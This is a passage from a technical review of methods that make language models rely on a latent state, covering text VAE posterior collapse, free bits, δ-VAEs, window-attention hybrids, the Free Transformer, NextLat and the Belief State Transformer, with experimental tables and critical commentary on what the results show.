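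The bottleneck brought no clear benefit in any of the tests. On data like the training data, all the models did well, with the ordinary transformer usually slightly ahead. To test generalisation in regression and classification, Mittal and colleagues drew new inputs from a distribution three times as wide. Every model did much worse on regression, though the ordinary transformer's performance dropped slightly less than that of the strict models. All the models did fairly well and about equally on classification, and also on the puzzles and gene data, which were tested with new combinations of familiar rules or genes.

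#### Finding the weak part

On most tasks, a linear probe could accurately read the true variables from the vector, although the model hadn't been trained to encode them. The exceptions were mainly complex nonlinear regression and classification, where the examples don't determine the variables well. Adding a training loss for encoding the true variables barely changed the results, apart from a small gain on the puzzles, so missing variables probably weren't the main problem.

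The researchers then replaced the learned predictor with the true rule. In linear regression, for example, the model converted its vector into a slope and multiplied it by $x$. With the true rule, the model generalised much better and solved most of the tasks. It did badly only when a neural network generated the data and the hidden variables were all of that network's weights, which are probably too hard to infer from the examples.

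A predictor can fail even when its input includes the right slope, because it still has to learn to multiply the slope by $x$. One of Mittal and colleagues' predictors was a ReLU network, which computes a piecewise linear function. Such a function can only approximate the product of two varying inputs, and training makes the approximation good only where there are data. If the slope is 2 and nearly all training inputs lie between −2 and 2, the network might output 9 at $x = 6$, where the correct answer is 12.

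This predictor does use the state. Mittal and colleagues checked this with interventions on Alchemy, a task where hidden rules determine how potions change stones. They took two sets of examples that differed in one part of the rules, found the component of the vector that encoded that part, and moved that component from one set to the other. The strict model's predictions then changed as the new rules required, including for pairs of rule sets that hadn't been used to find the component. The same procedure didn't work on the ordinary transformer. The bottleneck therefore made the model easier to inspect and control, but didn't improve generalisation.

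#### How far the finding goes

The regression test mainly challenged the predictor, because it changed only the new inputs. The examples and the hidden variables came from the same distribution as in training, so the test couldn't have revealed a weakness in how the encoder handles unusual examples. The puzzles and gene data did test the encoder on new combinations, but all the models handled those well.

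For the experiment with the true rule, Mittal and colleagues trained a new model around that rule, so its encoder wasn't the one they had probed. Attaching the true rule to the original, frozen encoder would show more directly whether its vectors were already accurate enough. The probe results suggest that they were, at least for linear regression. These results all come from small models trained from scratch, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

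Even with these limits, the results show that closing the bypass doesn't ensure that the predictor learns to use the state correctly. A strict mask only forces the prediction to depend on the state, and good accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that the predictor has learned the right rule for using it. Dedieu and colleagues avoided this problem in planning by giving their map to a shortest-path program, much as Mittal and colleagues supplied the true rule. A designer usually has no such program for predicting what a camera will show or what a user will reply, so the predictor has to learn the rule from data.

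## Restricting the decoder and rewarding use of the latent variable

Hiding the whole history from the decoder forces it to depend on the latent state, but it can also make predictions worse. Several methods leave the decoder some access to the history and change training to encourage it to use the latent. Some hide part of the history, which makes the latent more useful. Others reduce the KL penalty for storing information in it. Researchers developed most of these methods for text VAEs, whose decoders read the earlier words.

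### A sentence autoencoder with a KL of zero

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, wanted a language model that represents the overall features of a sentence, such as its topic and style, in a single vector. Their encoder, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), reads the whole sentence and outputs a Gaussian distribution over this latent vector. A second LSTM receives a sample from that distribution and predicts the sentence word by word. During training, it also receives the true earlier words as input.

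With the ordinary ELBO, nearly every training run ended with a KL of zero. Bowman and colleagues think the decoder is sensitive to the noise in the sampled latent, so it first learns to ignore the latent and predict from the earlier words. After that, almost no gradient reaches the encoder.

Their first remedy, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight $w$ that rises from 0 to 1 during training:

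$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

While $w$ is close to zero, the encoder can store information with almost no penalty. In a run on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the KL rose sharply at first, fell as $w$ increased, and then slowly rose again.

Once $w$ reaches 1, the objective is the ordinary ELBO. Annealing, like extra encoder updates, can therefore help if the collapse comes from the path that training takes, but not if the ELBO itself favours ignoring the latent. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), the KL usually still falls to zero under annealing unless the designer adds word dropout or stops training early. In *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* (2019), Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues tried a wide range of annealing schedules on CIFAR-10,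 a set of small colour images, and the KL collapsed as soon as $w$ approached 1.

The second remedy is word dropout. During training, each earlier word stays in the decoder's input with probability $k$, and otherwise a generic "unknown word" token replaces it. With $k = 0$, the decoder's input shows only how many words it has produced so far, so all other information about the sentence has to come from the latent variable. The table gives the loss on Penn Treebank test sentences in nats per sentence.

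| Decoder input | Language model without a latent | VAE, total | KL part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| No words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

In the first row, the latent reduces the reconstruction loss by one nat but adds two nats of KL divergence. In the second, it reduces the loss by 25 nats and adds 15. But the VAE whose decoder receives no words is still 25 nats worse than an ordinary language model, so the latent became useful mainly because the decoder was much weaker.

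These were small recurrent networks, and their scores are only of historical interest. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the VAE, because its figures are upper bounds on the true loss while the language model's are exact. Bowman and colleagues considered only VAEs with a clearly positive KL, so the first row shows how much using the latent raised the loss, not the lowest loss a VAE could reach.

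A latent variable can be useful even when it doesn't improve the likelihood. Bowman and colleagues trained models on sentences from novels and used them to fill in the last fifth of each sentence. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the completed sentences from real ones. Its accuracy was 28 percentage points above chance for the plain language model and 22 for the VAE. The task favoured the VAE because both models generate sentences from right to left. The plain model had to generate the last words without any information about the known ones, while the VAE could get that information through its latent.

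### Choosing which words to hide

*Learning to Drop Out* shows what word dropout does to the training objective. If $d_i$ is the probability of hiding the word before word $i$, the expected objective is the ordinary ELBO minus

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\sum_i d_i \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, x_{<i-1}, z)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i-1}, z)}\right].$$

The logarithm measures how much the previous word helps to predict the next one when the decoder already has the latent and all earlier words. Suppose the next word has probability 0.5 with the previous word visible and 0.1 with it hidden. Hiding the previous word raises the loss by $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, so a dropout rate of 40% adds 0.64 nats to the expected loss. If the latent raises the probability with the word hidden from 0.1 to 0.3, the added loss falls to 0.20 nats. The latent can therefore reduce the expected loss at this word by 0.44 nats,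 even if it contributes nothing when every word is visible.

Random dropout treats all words alike, although some help the decoder much more than others. *Learning to Drop Out* trains a second network, the adversary, to choose which words to hide. The adversary reads the whole sentence, scores each word and hides a fixed fraction of them. Training adjusts the VAE to raise the ELBO and the adversary to lower it. Without the fixed fraction, the adversary would hide everything. It learned to hide mainly verbs, nouns and question words such as "what" and "how", and mostly left punctuation visible.

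The results below are averages over five runs. Both columns are in nats, and a lower loss is better.

| Training | Yahoo, loss | Yahoo, KL | Yelp, loss | Yelp, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 328.8 | 4.2 | 356.4 | 2.3 |
| Random dropout, 40% of words | 329.5 | 14.4 | 354.2 | 5.9 |
| Adversarial dropout, 30% of words | 328.4 | 14.4 | 354.2 | 6.5 |

Random dropout more than tripled the KL on Yahoo but made the loss 0.7 nats worse. Adversarial dropout gave the same KL without making the loss worse. On Yelp, both kinds of dropout improved the loss by 2.2 nats, and the adversary added little. The paper takes the better predictions as support for its account that dropout moves information into the latent. But dropout can also reduce overfitting, and the comparison doesn't include a language model trained with the same dropout but without a latent.

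The paper also reports mutual information of 13.6 on Yahoo for both kinds of dropout. This looks too high if the units are nats, because identifying one of the 10,000 test sentences takes only 9.2 nats.

After training, the decoder can read every word again and might go back to relying mainly on the words. Neither the KL nor the mutual information measures how much it uses the latent then. Swapping latents between sentences while leaving all the words visible would test this.

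### Limiting how far back the decoder can read

A designer can also give the decoder a short receptive field, meaning that only the most recent inputs can affect its prediction. With a reach of $w$ words, the decoder is

$$p(x_i \mid z, x_{i-w}, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

When the decoder has access only to recent words, the latent variable has to supply any useful information from earlier in the text. The decoder can still use the recent words without going through the latent, which may suit the designer, since those words help more with grammar than with the topic of a long review.

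A decoder can reach further back than any single layer does. If each layer reads 128 positions back, information can move another 128 positions in every layer, so a 24-layer decoder can reach about 3,000 positions. Recurrent networks have no fixed limit, so restricting the decoder's reach usually requires a different kind of decoder.

*Learning to Drop Out* lists results for such a decoder, a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues built in 2017. On Yahoo, it had a KL of 10.0 and a perplexity of 63.9, compared with 4.2 and 60.3 for the recurrent VAE without dropout in the table above. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.) On Yelp, its KL was again higher, at 7.6 against 2.3, and its perplexity was slightly worse, at 41.1 against 40.1. The two decoders also differ in architecture, so the shorter reach may not account for the whole difference.

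### Attention windows next to a recurrent memory

Some recent language models combine attention to a window of recent tokens with a recurrent memory of everything before. Unlike the stored vectors of ordinary attention, the recurrent memory has a fixed size. In its simplest form, it is a matrix to which each token adds one term:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\, v_t^{\top},$$

where $v_t$ is the information to store and $\phi(k_t)$ determines how later tokens can retrieve it. This memory is a latent state, and the attention window is a route around it. There is no KL penalty here, so the question is only whether training gives the memory enough to do.

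*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) trained hybrids that alternate window attention with layers of xLSTM, a recurrent network that uses a gated version of this memory. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and windows ranging from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The wider window gave slightly better predictions on held-out code, with a perplexity of 2.523 against 2.551.

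The ranking reversed when the models had to retrieve a fact buried in a long text. On the simplest retrieval tasks with 131,000-token texts, models with short windows succeeded about 30% of the time, and the model with the 2,048-token window almost never did. Averaged over all retrieval tasks and lengths, the 128-token model scored 16 points higher.

Cabannes and colleagues' explanation is that most of the useful information in the training texts lies within 2,048 tokens, and the window retrieves it more precisely than the memory can, so the memory gets little training. In support, they trained a model with a 2,048-token window and no recurrent memory, and it did about as well at retrieval as the hybrid with the same window. With 128-token windows, the two kinds of model behaved differently. This is good evidence, but it compares separate models. Blanking the memory inside the trained hybrid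 would test directly how much the hybrid depends on it.

Their remedy is to switch between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens at random from batch to batch, and to use only the wide window for the last tenth of training. These are the results for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Window in training | Perplexity on code | Average on short tasks | Average on retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.291 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
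| 2,048 | 2.283 | 49.3 | 29.5 |
| Random, then 2,048 | 2.272 | 49.5 | 37.9 |
| No window, recurrent memory only | – | 48.2 | 37.2 |

The model trained with random windows scores best in every column, and it uses the wide window in all these tests. A wide window therefore doesn't prevent good retrieval, as long as the model sometimes trains without it. Word dropout and HybridThinker's mixed mask work in much the same way.

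At this size, the 128-token window beats the wide one by only 5 points, compared with 16 in the smaller models. With a random schedule that used the short window in half the batches, as in the smaller models, and no final wide-window stage, average retrieval was only 30.8, so Cabannes and colleagues raised the short window's share to three quarters.

Results on more realistic long texts are mixed. The researchers tested the smaller models on LongBench, which includes summarising and question answering, and Babilong, which hides reasoning problems in long books. With xLSTM as the memory, random windows did best on both. With Gated DeltaNet, a different recurrent memory, the model trained only with the wide window did best, scoring 11.4 on LongBench and 9.0 on Babilong, against 9.9 and 7.2 for random windows. The 128-token window did worst on both benchmarks with either memory. All the scores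 are low, so these differences may not mean much, but better retrieval of isolated facts evidently doesn't guarantee better use of long texts.

*Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes another design, in which only tokens that have left the window update the long-term memory, so the memory doesn't duplicate what the window still holds. But if most training predictions need only the window, the memory could still receive little training.

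### Free bits

The remaining methods leave the history visible and change what the latent costs. Free bits, which Kingma and colleagues proposed in 2016, waives the KL cost up to a threshold $\kappa$. The penalty becomes

$$\max(0,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \kappa).$$

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, a latent with a KL of 0.1 or 0.5 has no penalty, and one with a KL of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.3. The model can therefore use the latent up to 0.5 nats without penalty, but the threshold doesn't force it to. DreamerV3 applies the same rule when it turns off its KL term below 1 nat (1.44 bits).

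In the two-coin example, naming the coin takes one bit and saves about one bit over the four tosses, so the ordinary ELBO gives no reason to do it. With one free bit, the training loss leaves out the bit used to name the coin but still includes the saving. The loss for four heads therefore falls from 1.61 bits to 0.61, although sending the message still takes 1.61 bits and the model of the coins is no better.

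If training doesn't penalize storing information in the latent, using it usually helps the decoder, because the encoder has read words that the decoder hasn't yet predicted. But if the decoder has already learned to ignore the latent, removing the penalty doesn't by itself restore the training signal.

### Free bits in a modern language model

Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, used free bits to add a latent to a standard transformer. The model has one latent for each token, a code chosen from 65,536 possibilities, which enters halfway through the network. During training, an encoder chooses the codes. It reuses the first half of the transformer and adds one layer that can read the whole sequence, including later tokens. During generation, the model draws the codes for new tokens at random. Fleuret applies the threshold separately to each token:

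$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(t)} - \kappa\big).$$

Unused allowance at one token doesn't carry over to another. With a threshold of 0.5 bits per token and ten tokens, a KL of 0.5 bits at every token incurs no penalty, but concentrating the same total of 5 bits at one token incurs a penalty on 4.5 bits.

Fleuret first tested small models on artificial strings. Each string has 64 underscores, a run of eight identical letters at a random position, and exclamation marks that replace each character with probability 1/16. To find out what the latent stored, he generated several strings with the same codes and looked for features that stayed the same.

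| Threshold per token | Total allowance over 64 characters | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Nothing obvious |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | Roughly where the letters appear |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | The position and most of the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | Nearly everything, but the strings are wrong |

These results fit the amount of information in the strings. Specifying the position of the letters takes about 5.8 bits and specifying the exclamation marks about 21.6, so an 8-bit allowance covers only the position and a 64-bit allowance covers both. At 512 bits, the encoder can copy the whole string into the codes, and the decoder learns to read that copy. When the model generates new text, the codes are random and contain no copy, so the output is garbled.

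The same failure occurred in full-size language models at a threshold of 4 bits per token. Training loss and benchmark performance both collapsed. Fleuret points out that the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model needs only about 2.6 bits to encode each token, so 4 bits are enough to transmit the token itself.

Lower thresholds avoided copying, but it's less clear how much the latent contributed. The prediction loss was roughly 2 nats and differed by only about 0.01 nats between the tested thresholds. Raising the threshold from a quarter of a bit to 2 bits lets the latent carry another 1.2 nats per token. If the encoder had filled this allowance with useful information about the tokens, the loss should have fallen much further. Fleuret reports that the KL quickly drops below the threshold and stays there, but not how far below. So either the encoder left much of the allowance unused, or much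 of what it stored didn't help the decoder.

The benchmark results are more encouraging. Fleuret trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a threshold of half a bit. Its scores, averaged over the last third of training, were 59.6% on MMLU, against 56.7% for an ordinary transformer, and 73.3% on CommonsenseQA, against 68.9%. It scored 1 to 3 points higher than the ordinary transformer on two programming benchmarks and one school mathematics benchmark. On the other eleven, the two models scored within a point of each other.

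He chose a threshold of half a bit after shorter runs whose results varied a lot. On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model scored 35.6%, while the four thresholds gave 29.2%, 45.0%, 34.6% and 32.4%. The gains on MMLU and CommonsenseQA appeared again in the longer run, which partly confirms the choice. But the new model also has an extra layer, which adds about 3% to the computation and processes the prompt in both directions at test time. Some of the gain could come from this extra pass rather than from the latent. Testing a model with the same layer but no random codes would help separate the two effects, as would swapping codes between prompts.

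### A KL that can't reach zero

Razavi and colleagues' δ-VAEs keep the ordinary ELBO but restrict the distributions so that the KL always stays above a chosen value $\delta$. The simplest version fixes the encoder's variance at a different value from the prior's. If the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder's variance is always 0.25, the smallest possible KL is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25\right) = 0.32 \text{ nats}.$$

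An encoder can meet this minimum KL by outputting a mean of zero for every sentence, in which case the latent carries no information about the sentence.

The restriction helps because it reduces the extra KL needed to carry information. Suppose the encoder instead spreads its means across sentences so that they have a variance of 0.75. Its average distribution then matches the prior, and the latent carries 0.69 nats of information, equal to the total KL. The restriction already forces a KL of at least 0.32, so carrying this information adds only 0.37. In an ordinary VAE, it would add the full 0.69.

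For sequences, Razavi and colleagues use a prior in which each latent resembles the one before:

$$z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1 - \alpha^2).$$

Given the input, the encoder samples each latent independently, so its distribution can't match the correlation in the prior. For $n$ steps and latents with $d$ dimensions, this gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big[(n-2)\ln(1+\alpha_k^2) - \ln(1-\alpha_k^2)\Big].$$

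In their derivation, an encoder reaches this minimum with means of zero and variances that don't depend on the input, so here too it can meet the requirement without storing any information about the input.

In the text experiment, each token has a two-dimensional latent, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 in one dimension and 0.4 in the other. For a long text, the formula gives a minimum KL of about 0.09 nats per token. The trained model had a KL of 0.20, and an encoder that ignored the text could have a KL nearly half as large. The total loss on LM1B, a billion-word dataset, was 3.61 nats per token, compared with 3.55 for the same kind of decoder without latents.

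Razavi and colleagues then trained a more flexible prior to match the encoder's average output, without changing the encoder or decoder. This reduced the text model's loss to 3.58 and its KL to 0.17. On CIFAR-10, the same step cut the KL by more than half, about 30 bits per image. Since the encoder hadn't changed, the latents held as much information as before, and the removed portion of the KL had come from the mismatch with the original prior.

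With the new prior, the image models matched their counterparts without latents, at 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.77 on small ImageNet pictures. The decoder also used the latents. Images generated from the same latent shared their background colour and the size and layout of the objects but differed in detail. For the model that stored the most information in its latents, a simple classifier given only the latents identified the subject of 68% of CIFAR-10 images, although a better likelihood didn't always mean better classification.

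#### Encoding only what comes next

The text model's encoder reads only the current and later tokens, because the decoder already has the earlier ones. Razavi and colleagues argue that a latent that helps with a single prediction can reduce the prediction loss by at most the KL it adds, whereas one that helps with several later predictions adds to the KL once and reduces the loss on each of them. But in the coin example, identifying the coin helps to predict all four tosses, and the total reduction in loss still only equals the added KL. Razavi and colleagues' own experiment is consistent with the coin example. Without the restriction on the distributions, the KL fell to almost zero within a few thousand training steps, whether or not the encoder could read the earlier tokens.

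#### When the KL is high and the latent is useless

A discrete code can also have a high KL and carry no information. If the prior makes eight codes equally likely, an encoder that outputs the same code for every input has a KL of three bits.

The latent may instead hold real information that the decoder ignores. The ordinary ELBO discourages this, but free bits removes that pressure below the threshold, and a δ-VAE weakens it by reducing the added KL penalty for storing information. A positive KL is therefore weaker evidence that the decoder uses the latent with these methods than in an ordinary VAE. A much better check is to generate several samples from the same latent, as Fleuret did for his artificial strings and Razavi and colleagues did for images.

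Razavi and colleagues found free bits difficult to tune on CIFAR-10, partly because the penalty changes abruptly at the threshold. Fleuret reports that his model's training loss was no more unstable than an ordinary transformer's, though its benchmark scores often fluctuated during training. The two models differ too much for these results to show which method is generally easier to train.

The table lists the main methods, with costs from the experiments above.

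| Method | What it changes | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Raises the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 | Needs a tuned schedule; no separate figure for lost accuracy | The KL can fall to zero once the weight reaches 1 |
| Random word dropout | Hides random earlier words in training | 0.7 nats per text on Yahoo; a gain of 2.2 on Yelp | The decoder may rely on the words again when all are visible |
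| Adversarial word dropout | Hides the words that help the decoder most | No measured loss in accuracy; a second network to train | The same as for random dropout |
| Short receptive field | Hides everything beyond a fixed distance | Perplexity of 63.9 against 60.3 on Yahoo, with a different decoder | Nearby words still bypass the latent |
| Short attention window | Leaves older tokens to the recurrent memory | Perplexity of 2.551 against 2.523 on code | Worse results on realistic long texts |
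| Random attention windows | Sometimes removes the wide window in training | No loss in perplexity | The benefit on realistic texts depends on the type of memory |
| Free bits | Waives the KL cost up to a threshold | About 3% more computing in the 8-billion-parameter Free Transformer | The latent may stay empty, hold unused information or copy the target |
| δ-VAE | Keeps the KL above a minimum | 0.03 to 0.06 nats per token on LM1B | The KL may come from a mismatch with the prior |

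## Training the state to predict its successor, and training on rollouts

A designer can also add a loss on the state itself, without changing how much of the history the decoder sees or the penalty for using the latent. The transformer keeps its full attention, but the loss penalises it when a state lacks information needed to predict the next state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues describe one version, NextLat, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, published in November 2025 and since revised.

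### One state predicts the next

The state $s_t$ is the transformer's final-layer vector at position $t$, from which the output head computes the probabilities for token $x_{t+1}$. During training, a small three-layer network $f$ receives that vector and the true next token, and predicts the next state:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = s_t + f(s_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The transformer computes the real $s_{t+1}$ by attending to the whole history, but the small network has to predict the same vector without it. If it can't, the error flows back through $f$ into $s_t$ and trains the transformer to put the missing information there.

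Suppose the tokens describe the day of the agent with the key. At the words "opens the drawer", the transformer attends to a much earlier line that mentions the key, so its state there makes "key" likely. The small network can predict this state from the previous one only if the previous one already contains information about the key. Once it does, that information becomes part of the target for the state before it, and so on back through the corridor.

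The main loss is a regression on the state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = \text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}[s_{t+1}],\, \hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

Smooth L1 grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones. As before, sg means that training treats the target as a constant. Without it, the transformer could also lower the loss by making its states easier to predict, for instance by dropping details. The next-token loss prevents complete collapse, since the states still have to predict tokens. But Teoh and colleagues found that stopping the gradient gave more predictive states and was necessary for high accuracy on two of their tasks.

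A small error in the vector can still matter a lot if the output head is sensitive to it. A further loss therefore compares the token probabilities that follow from the real and the predicted state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{sg}[s_{t+1}])\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat s_{t+1})\big).$$

Training freezes the output head for this term, because the head could otherwise reduce the loss by becoming less sensitive to the difference between the two states.

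In the multi-step version, $f$ runs for $d$ steps from its own predicted states, receiving the true token at each step, and training averages both losses over those steps. The full objective is the ordinary next-token loss plus a weighted sum of the two new losses. After training, the designer can discard $f$ and run the transformer as usual.

### The belief-state theorem

Teoh and colleagues prove that the state is a belief state if two conditions hold after every history. For an ordinary transformer, which always computes the same state from the same history, they are

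$$p(x_{t+1} \mid s_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_{t+1}),$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $F$ is the update that the small network has learned. The formal proof works backwards from the end of the sequence, but the idea is simple. The state gives the right probabilities for the next token. For any choice of that token, $F$ gives the next state, which gives the right probabilities for the token after it. Multiplying these probabilities gives

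$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{j=t}^{T-1} p(x_{j+1} \mid s_j),$$

and every state on the right can be worked out from $s_t$ and the tokens. The state therefore contains everything in the history that matters for the future.

The corridor state without the key meets the first condition but not the second. Predicting one step ahead is enough for the theorem, and longer rollouts only give a richer training signal. By contrast, joint multi-token prediction trains the state to predict the next few tokens together. It guarantees a belief state only if those tokens always distinguish one future from another, which they don't in a long enough corridor.

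The theorem assumes that training meets both conditions exactly, and it gives no bound for a model that meets them only approximately. It also doesn't imply that the state is compact, because a state that copied the whole history would satisfy both conditions. Any compression has to come from the limited width of the vector or from the training process.

The guarantee also depends on $f$ having no other source of information. Teoh and colleagues expect larger models to need a more powerful $f$, and warn that if $f$ attends to all earlier states, it could look up the past directly. That would recreate the bypass inside $f$, which is meant to discourage it. They suggest letting $f$ read only the last few states and treating that window as the state.

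### What the loss changes in practice

The clearest test of compactness uses random taxi routes through Manhattan, where the right state is known to be the current intersection and the destination. Teoh and colleagues trained on 91 million routes and compared NextLat with an ordinary transformer and two methods that predict several tokens ahead. NextLat and the two multi-token methods used a horizon of eight steps.

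| Training | Valid new routes | Valid routes with detours | Same continuation from the same place | Effective rank of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| Next token only | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |

The fourth column gives the share of cases where a model produces the same continuation after two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the states vary, so a lower value means a more compact representation.

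Every model scored 100% at predicting a legal next turn on routes like those in training, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. NextLat's states are about three times as compact as the ordinary transformer's, but only slightly more compact than those of multi-token prediction, which has no belief-state guarantee. The two methods also tie on detours. Much of the gain over the ordinary transformer may therefore come from predicting further ahead. NextLat is better at giving the same continuation from the same place, which is better evidence that the new loss helps.

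Results on Countdown separate the effect of the loss from that of the horizon more clearly. In this arithmetic puzzle, the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. An ordinary transformer solved 33.1% of the problems.

| Training | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Joint multi-token | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

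With a one-step horizon, NextLat leads by more than 15 points. With eight steps, it leads multi-token prediction by only 1.4 points, so its main benefit here is that it works with a short horizon. The regression on states contributes more than the KL loss, reaching 50.7% alone compared with 38.2%.

NextLat also solved nearly all path-star problems on three kinds of graph, with the same 200,000 training examples and range of node labels as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. Teacher forcing still allowed the easy look-up, so this result supports Frydenlund's view that a model can learn the task while the shortcut is still available. With NextLat, the state at the start node has to support predictions several nodes ahead. Predicting the node just before the target takes only one backward look-up, which may give the model an easier problem to learn from. But this can't be the whole explanation,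 because multi-token prediction includes the same easier problem and didn't solve all three graphs.

Adding the NextLat loss to Mamba also raised its success rate considerably on one of these graphs. Mamba already has to carry the past in a fixed-size state, so the loss seems to do more than compensate for a transformer's ability to look back at earlier tokens.

The results for natural language are weaker. On short children's stories, NextLat matched the ordinary transformer's next-token accuracy, and linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead better from its states than from the other models' states. But with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of web text, NextLat made next-token prediction slightly worse, raising perplexity from 10.52 to 10.83 with one step and 10.88 with two. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.79% with one step and 59.21% with two, against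 58.82% for the ordinary model. Teoh and colleagues call the improvement with two steps modest and inconsistent across tasks, and it is small enough that it may be noise.

The one-step version trains at the same speed as an ordinary transformer of this size. The eight-step version trains at a little over half that speed, because $f$ has to compute the steps in sequence.

### Predicting from both ends

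*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reaches a belief state by a different route. One transformer reads the start of a sequence and another reads the end, and from their two vectors the model predicts the token after the start and the token before the end. Given "the key" and "the drawer" from the sentence "the key is in the drawer", it should predict "is" and "in". If $u_t$ is the vector for the first $t$ tokens and $v_{t+k}$ the vector for everything from position $t+k$, the loss is

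$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid u_t, v_{t+k}) - \log p(x_{t+k-1} \mid u_t, v_{t+k}).$$

Training covers all ways of choosing a start and an end, including an empty end. This is what makes $u_t$ sufficient. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole future can be built up from the last token backwards:

$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} P(x_j \mid x_{1:t},\, x_{j+1:T}).$$

The model learns to predict each factor, which is the probability of the token just before a given ending. Since it reads the start only through $u_t$, that vector has to hold everything about the start that affects any of these predictions.

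*The Belief State Transformer* credits this compact state for the model's success on planning problems that ordinary transformers fail to solve. In its ablations, every component was necessary on the difficult problems. The model also beat a standard infilling method at writing stories towards a known ending. The experiments were small-scale, and they don't isolate the effect of compactness, because the model also gets many more training signals from each sequence than an ordinary transformer does.

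Training on those extra signals takes a lot of compute. A sequence of 256 tokens has roughly 33,000 pairs of a start and an end. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison on web text, the method trained more than three times as slowly as NextLat, even when it used only a tenth of the pairs. It solved 42.3% of the Countdown problems and two of the three kinds of path-star graph, but began to fail on the largest. The original experiments used an easier version of the graph task, with fewer node labels and with new graphs throughout training.

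### A test with little data

Learning a state that summarises the past might be especially useful when training data are scarce. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tested one-step NextLat on models trained on 10 million words. Most of these models also had a modified attention mechanism that handles relations between words separately from the words' content.

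NextLat's effect on grammar was uncertain. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, NextLat scored 0.83 points higher than next-token training in the best-matched comparison. But across all the models with modified attention, the training objective had no significant effect (p = 0.216). The change in attention raised scores by about 2.5 points.

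Probabilities from models trained with NextLat explained more of the variation in human reading times and brain responses than those from models with ordinary training (p < 0.001), but the share of variance explained rose by only about 0.002. Brasoveanu and colleagues had expected this improvement because people also have to compress what they read as they go.

With 100 million words, ordinary training scored 0.06 points higher on BLiMP, a difference far smaller than the spread between repeated runs. NextLat did better on five of seven tasks after fine-tuning, but the two models in that comparison also differed in size.

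Brasoveanu and colleagues didn't test what the states contained, so these results don't refute the belief-state theorem. Each BLiMP item is also a single short sentence, so a better summary of a long history could hardly help with it. But the results do suggest that the loss doesn't generally make up for a shortage of text.

### An informative state can still go unused

NextLat makes $s_t$ more informative, but the transformer doesn't predict the rest of the sequence from it. Later positions attend to vectors from the layers below, never to the final-layer output. Replacing $s_t$ would therefore change the probabilities for the next token and affect later tokens only through the choice of that token. The loss may well change how the transformer computes $s_{t+1}$, as the taxi results suggest, but the transformer still computes it from the history rather than from $s_t$.

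The direct test of whether the state is sufficient is a rollout in which $f$ starts from $s_t$ without the history.

Teoh and colleagues ran such a test on a problem with a small, exactly known state. Each token names one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and the model has to report the combined result so far, which takes at most 5.9 bits to record. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 tokens and tested them on 36. The transformers failed beyond the training length, with or without NextLat. They then ran $f$ alone, using the transformer only to produce the state after the first token, and $f$ was still more than 95% accurate at 36 tokens.

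The state and its update were therefore enough for the task. The transformer that supplied the training targets failed on the same sequences, so its own predictions must have bypassed the state rather than depended on this update.

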